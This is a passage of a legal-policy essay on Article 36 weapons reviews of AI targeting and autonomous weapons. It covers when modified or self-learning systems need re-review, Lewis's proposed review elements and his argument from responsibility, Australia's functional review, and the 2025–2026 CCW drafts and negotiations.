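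They are harder to reconcile when only the surroundings change. Buchan refers to changes in the weapon, means or method, and moving the phone system to a new district is not clearly any of these. Yet he also says that a State must review an unchanged weapon again if the State's legal obligations change. It is hard to see why a new treaty should trigger a review if a doubling of wrong flags does not. A British policy statement he quotes is broader, since it requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". A reviewer can avoid the problem by approving the phone system only for the district where the State tested it, so that any move needs a new decision.

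In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose using a change's effects to decide whether a system needs a new review. They take this test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, which calls for a new review after significant changes but not after minor ones that leave operational effects unaltered. The test suits software well, because a tiny edit can change whom a system flags, while a complete rewrite may change nothing that matters legally. They admit that the line between significant and minor changes is hard to define in practice.

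### Systems that learn in use

All of these tests are harder to apply if the software changes itself. Buchan accepts that even thorough testing has limits for such systems, because they can develop new behaviour after deployment. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) argues that the traditional review is insufficient for autonomous weapons generally, and that reviews will require greater participation in the weapons' study and development.

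Repeated reviews in the field could help, but they may come too late. Suppose the phone system learns on Monday to treat visits to a particular mosque as suspicious, and lawyers examine it on Friday. Staff may by then have relied on this unreviewed behaviour for four days, although the purpose of Article 36 is to assess a weapon before its use. Each review would therefore have to cover everything the system could plausibly learn before the next one, which is realistic only if engineers restrict what it can learn. They might let it get better at recognising that someone has replaced a broken phone, but prevent it from flagging people on weaker evidence.

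Lawyers and engineers may be unable to reach a system at the front to review it, and if 50 copies learn separately, they may have to review 50 different systems. Forbidding learning in the field is simpler. Engineers can instead retrain a copy elsewhere, test it and release it as a new version. This takes longer but gives the reviewer a fixed version to examine.

### Tyres on tanks

An enemy can exploit that delay. In a scenario discussed at a symposium in May 2025, the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. The weapons need a software update, perhaps within hours, and the enemy can then try another disguise. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the problem in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and see a similar cycle of rapid adaptation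 in Ukraine.

Under US Army policy, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office must conduct a new review. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest that lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews, or that regional commands could review modifications to a system whose basic version has already passed. They also propose a board to fast-track urgent cases. Vestner and Borgesano see a possible model in Germany, which reviews cyber tools as part of operational planning. These proposals would all save time, but some would move the decision closer to the front, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers there have enough technical knowledge.

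McKee and Colclough leave open whether retraining a weapon to recognise a new enemy tactic is a substantial change. The tyre update may be one, even though the weapon still attacks tanks, because it creates a legal risk. Software that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might attack a lorry delivering tyres. The original failure does not endanger civilians, and SIPRI treats missed military targets as an operational problem rather than a humanitarian one.

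A reviewer could prepare for this in the original approval by requiring engineers to keep a standard set of test images of civilian vehicles. When the enemy starts using tyres, the engineers would add pictures of civilian vehicles carrying them. If the updated software mistook no more of these vehicles for tanks than the previous version did, they could release it under the existing approval. Otherwise, lawyers would have to review it first. The test might take only minutes, but finding suitable pictures could take much longer. Until the engineers have them, the force could keep the old software and use weapons aimed by people against the disguised tanks.

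## How far the law requires the elements, and how the list has been used

A weekly audit or an expiry date would make the phone system safer even if no law required it. Whether the law requires it still matters, because a State can drop a good practice when it becomes inconvenient, but not a legal duty. Lewis took no position on which elements are legal duties, so a reviewer has to work that out from other sources.

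Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring only a legal assessment. A reviewer need not judge how efficient a weapon is, whether it meets moral standards or principles of responsible AI, when it would be wise to use it, or whether it is worth the money. On this reading, some of Lewis's elements seem out of place, such as predictive maintenance, which sounds like an engineering task.

But Buchan also expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is "explainable, predictable, and secure". His distinction therefore seems to exclude technical questions only when the answer has no bearing on a legal question. The reviewer doesn't need to consider the speed of the phone system's servers unless slow results would mislead staff about where someone is, but must always consider how many civilians the system wrongly flags.

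Tobias Vestner and Ellie Templeton go further in a 2021 article for *International Law Studies*. They argue that the technical and legal assessments merge into one, because engineers have to translate the law into specifications that a system can follow. In practice, the disagreement is about whether lawyers can wait for test results or must help to design the tests. For the phone system, lawyers should help, because engineers might otherwise report only its misleading 95% accuracy.

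States have accepted that a review should cover some technical facts. In 2023 their Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed that reviews should consider "technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of targets". Rain Liivoja, who has taken part in the group's meetings, quotes the passage in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*. The passage isn't binding, and it is far less detailed than Lewis's list.

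### Discretion and the Martens Clause

A commenter on Lewis's ICRC blog post thought that many of the elements "fall within a State's prerogative" to decide how it conducts reviews. The commenter suggested that a State might consider the elements under the Martens Clause and then decide whether each is an existing obligation or a matter of policy.

The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and Article 1(2) of the Protocol contains a modern version. Buchan would use the clause only to interpret other rules. The opposing view treats it as a separate test, and Buchan traces that view to two judges who dissented from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The United States rejected that view in 2015, telling other States that the clause is not a rule that "prohibits any particular weapon".

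The dispute matters most for Lewis's elements on legal agency and value decisions. If the clause is a separate test, a system that chooses whom to kill might fail its review without breaking any other rule. If the clause is only an aid to interpretation, a reviewer could use it to read an unclear rule more strictly, but would still need the rule. The clause gives little support to the more technical elements on either view, because it would be hard to identify a dictate of public conscience about something like software dependencies.

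The commenter is right that States have discretion over procedure, but a binding rule does not become optional when a State reviews it under another heading. Discretion matters more for the standard a system must meet, which the commenter also raised. IHL sets no error rate for software that recommends targets, so a State has to decide whether the software must match a person who does everything feasible to distinguish civilians, or do better.

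### Which elements are duties

Preventing normative inversion has the firmest legal basis, because Article 50(1) already contains the presumption of civilian status. A State must therefore correct any inversion, whatever its policy on AI.

The law forbids the breaches that biases or proxies lead to, but not the biases or proxies themselves. The need for explainability depends on how far staff rely on the output.

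Predictive maintenance is the clearest example of an element that is good practice rather than a legal requirement. If engineers replaced the phone system's model every month, whether or not it showed signs of failing, they would not be doing predictive maintenance, but they might still comply with every rule of IHL. Similarly, no rule requires a State to document its software's dependencies as an end in itself.

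Article 36 does, however, require the State to determine whether the weapon's use would be lawful. If reviewers cannot predict how a system will treat civilians without understanding its dependencies, they must investigate those dependencies to meet that duty. An element can therefore be legally required for some systems but not for others.

### Lewis's argument from responsibility

Lewis (2020) gave a partial answer in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, where he asked what must be true of a use of AI before anyone can apply the rules on responsibility to it. For States, those rules cover attribution, breach, excuses and consequences. Lewis took an existing obligation and worked out which "specific attributes" a use would need before anyone could tell whether the State had breached that obligation.

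His most detailed example is Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol. A force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lewis derives ten attributes from this sentence:

- People must be able to cancel the attack and to suspend it (two attributes).
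- They must be able to discern whether the target is a military objective and whether it has special protection (two).
- They must be able to discern the civilian deaths, the injuries and the damage to civilian objects that the attack may cause, as well as any combination of these (four).
- They must be able to discern the expected military advantage, and to judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to it (two).

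Suppose staff have confirmed from other evidence that a man on the phone system's list is a fighter, and an aircraft is on its way to attack him. Ten minutes before the strike, his phone enters a hospital. If the system updates locations only once an hour, staff who rely on it will not know. If it updates every minute but the analyst who sees the change cannot reach the crew, nobody can cancel the attack. Each use lacks an attribute on Lewis's list of ten, even if the software works as its engineers intended. Switching off the phone system would not stop the aircraft. A deactivation threshold, his tenth element in 2019, is therefore not enough to satisfy Article 57(2)(b).

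Read alone, this duty might begin only when the facts have "become apparent", and so might not oblige anyone to make them discernible. But the separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets makes it hard to defend a system that keeps its users ignorant of those facts.

Lewis also considers a State's duty to stop a continuing wrongful act. To meet it, the State must be able to recognise the first breach and tell whether later uses continue it. If the phone system's errors led to one unlawful strike, staff would have to know whether the next strike relied on the same errors. This duty gives ongoing monitoring a stronger legal basis than the 2019 list did. For individuals, he infers from the statute of the International Criminal Court that a use of AI may need to help the people involved be aware of the relevant circumstances and consequences.

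Reconstructability supports all of these inquiries. In 2019 people had to be able to reconstruct a use "both during and after employment", but in 2020 Lewis widened this to "before, during, and after". This makes the element more useful to a reviewer, who could ask for a full trace of a trial decision before approving the system. Lewis also suggested that uses of AI may need to be open to "external" legal scrutiny, a word the 2019 guidepost did not use. Records that only the targeting unit could inspect would not meet that standard.

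Lewis's argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to illegality. Rules on responsibility determine what follows from a breach, and they do not usually forbid conduct just because a breach would be hard to prove. A soldier who fires a rifle alone at night may leave no usable evidence, but that does not make the rifle unlawful. A missing attribute can even make responsibility easier to establish, since a force that attacks with no means of telling civilians from combatants has probably already broken the rule of distinction. Lewis is suitably cautious, writing that such uses "may arguably be impermissible". His argument is most convincing for attributes that restate part of an existing duty, such as the ability to cancel an attack, and less convincing for those that mainly concern proof, such as reconstructability.

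He also leaves open how far AI may help people make the legal judgments involved, including whether civilian harm would be excessive. In the eighth element on his list, he had raised the stricter idea of reserving such judgments "only to humans". In 2020 he called the question of how far people may rely on AI "a key area that warrants attention".

### Does this avoid the case for new law?

Lewis anticipates the objection that his approach sidesteps calls for new law because it examines only existing obligations. He replies that the objection assumes those calls are specific enough to show what a new obligation would involve, which is disputed. Listing the necessary attributes would show in more detail what the law already requires, so States could see what is missing. He thinks this would help all States, whatever their position on a treaty.

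The first part of this reply is weaker than it was. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed precise wording for two rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC describes these rules as additional to existing IHL, so an analysis of existing duties would not produce them.

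The second part is more convincing. Liivoja recalls that States seeking a ban were at first suspicious of legal reviews, because the States that promoted reviews most strongly also opposed any new law. He sees no contradiction between reviews and new law. A review tests a weapon against whatever law binds the State, including any future treaty, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would achieve little if nobody checked whether a weapon was predictable.

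### Citation, adoption and secrecy

Lewis's 2020 article cites the 2019 list as support for its broad definition of AI, as an example of work on weapons reviews, and as the source of reconstructability and its guidepost. These citations show how he developed his own idea, but they are not evidence that any government adopted it, and he does not report that one had.

A State would adopt the list by instructing its reviewers to use it, or at least to assess particular elements from it. Outsiders might never learn of such an instruction because, as Buchan notes, States often classify their reviews. Fighters could learn from a published review of the phone system which habits to change. Liivoja adds that commercial sensitivities limit what States share, and that even fewer States publish reviews than conduct them.

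A government could therefore apply all sixteen elements without anyone outside knowing, or publicly endorse careful reviews while conducting superficial ones. Buchan reports that secrecy has led to doubts about whether States conduct reviews rigorously, or at all. France has proposed that States exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. This exchange would show what reviewers are supposed to ask, but not how well they conduct the reviews.

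### Australia's guide and the functional review

Australia has been unusually open about its legal reviews of weapons. Copeland describes its revised review guide in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The first part covers definitions, procedure and responsibilities, and the second takes legal officers through a traditional review. The third adds a "functional review" for new technology, including autonomous weapons. Australia planned to test the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months.

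A traditional review normally leaves commanders to apply the targeting rules, but an autonomous weapon performs some of the targeting itself. Copeland therefore proposes that reviewers identify each function that targeting law governs, set the standard of compliance, and obtain performance data for the places where the weapon will operate. They then analyse the legal risk, decide how much human control is needed, and confirm who is responsible, and they also check for problems with reliability, predictability and explainability. Tests should vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation, since a weapon may perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another.

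The table compares Lewis's elements with Copeland's outline and with the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) was discussing in December 2025. "Absent" means the text does not specifically mention the element. Copeland's post is only a summary, so the full Australian guide may cover more.

| Lewis's element | Functional review (2024) | Draft instrument (December 2025) |
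|---|---|---|
| Legal agency | Level of human control | Humans assess legal obligations |
| Attributability | Lines of human responsibility | States and individuals remain accountable |
| Explainability | Explainability problems that create legal risk | Partial: understandable interfaces |
| Reconstructability | Absent | Partial: investigation of incidents |
| Proxies | Absent | Absent |
| Human intent and knowledge | Absent | Users understand capabilities and limits |
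| Normative inversion | Absent | Absent |
| Value decisions | Partial: human control | Partial: human legal assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring of legality during use | Partial: measures throughout the life cycle |
| Deactivation and additional review | Absent | Timely deactivation; review of significant changes |
| Critical safety features | Absent | Absent |
| Improvisation | Absent | Limits on changes the system makes to its mission |
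| Representations | Absent | Absent |
| Biases | Absent | Measures against data bias and automation bias |
| Dependencies | Absent | Absent |
| Predictive maintenance | Absent | Absent |

The overlap is greatest on human responsibility and control. Lewis's list and the two texts start from the same body of law, and States were discussing human responsibility before he published the list, so the overlap does not show that he influenced either text. Most of the elements missing from both texts concern the internal workings of the software. Both also omit normative inversion, which is more surprising because it has a firm legal basis. The draft prohibits attacks on civilians but does not mention the presumption that protects people in case of doubt.

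Neither text mentions proxies by name, but the ICRC's proposed ban would cover some of them. A target profile is a proxy, since the weapon attacks whatever matches it. Lewis would have a reviewer assess whether a particular proxy is permissible, whereas the ICRC would ban profiles of people in every autonomous weapon. The ICRC also prefers that targets be objects that are military by nature, for a similar reason. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may look the same but be purely civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it.

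Copeland and the draft also call for realistic testing, which Lewis recommends elsewhere but does not include in his sixteen elements. The elements also lack the draft's proposed limits on the area and duration of an operation and on the number of engagements.

The draft's wording gives some indication of what States regarded as existing law. The draft says that using a weapon "is prohibited" if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. It lists measures against bias among the steps that States "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". Legal reviews appear under the same "should", although Article 36 requires every party to the Protocol to conduct them. The softer wording probably accommodates States, such as the United States, that have not joined the Protocol.

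### The Geneva meetings of 2026

By July 2026, according to the ICRC, a later draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is close to Lewis's reconstructability, so this draft was nearer to his list than the December draft. The ICRC argued that these requirements helped implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, and urged States to keep them.

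The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. The earlier drafts therefore show which elements States discussed, but not which ones they finally accepted.

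The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could still affect reviews. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warns that the looser wording could cover parts of a network merely because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review those parts under Article 36 even if they are neither weapons nor means of warfare. The phone system falls outside the definition while people choose the targets, but might fall within it if a unit connected it to autonomous drones.

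The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article openly critical of the outcome. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia was able to block the word "negotiate". Løvold writes that Russia also reportedly objected to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the United States helped weaken the text.

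On 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding. A single State can still block a binding text, so reviewers may have to keep judging autonomous weapons for years under the existing general rules.
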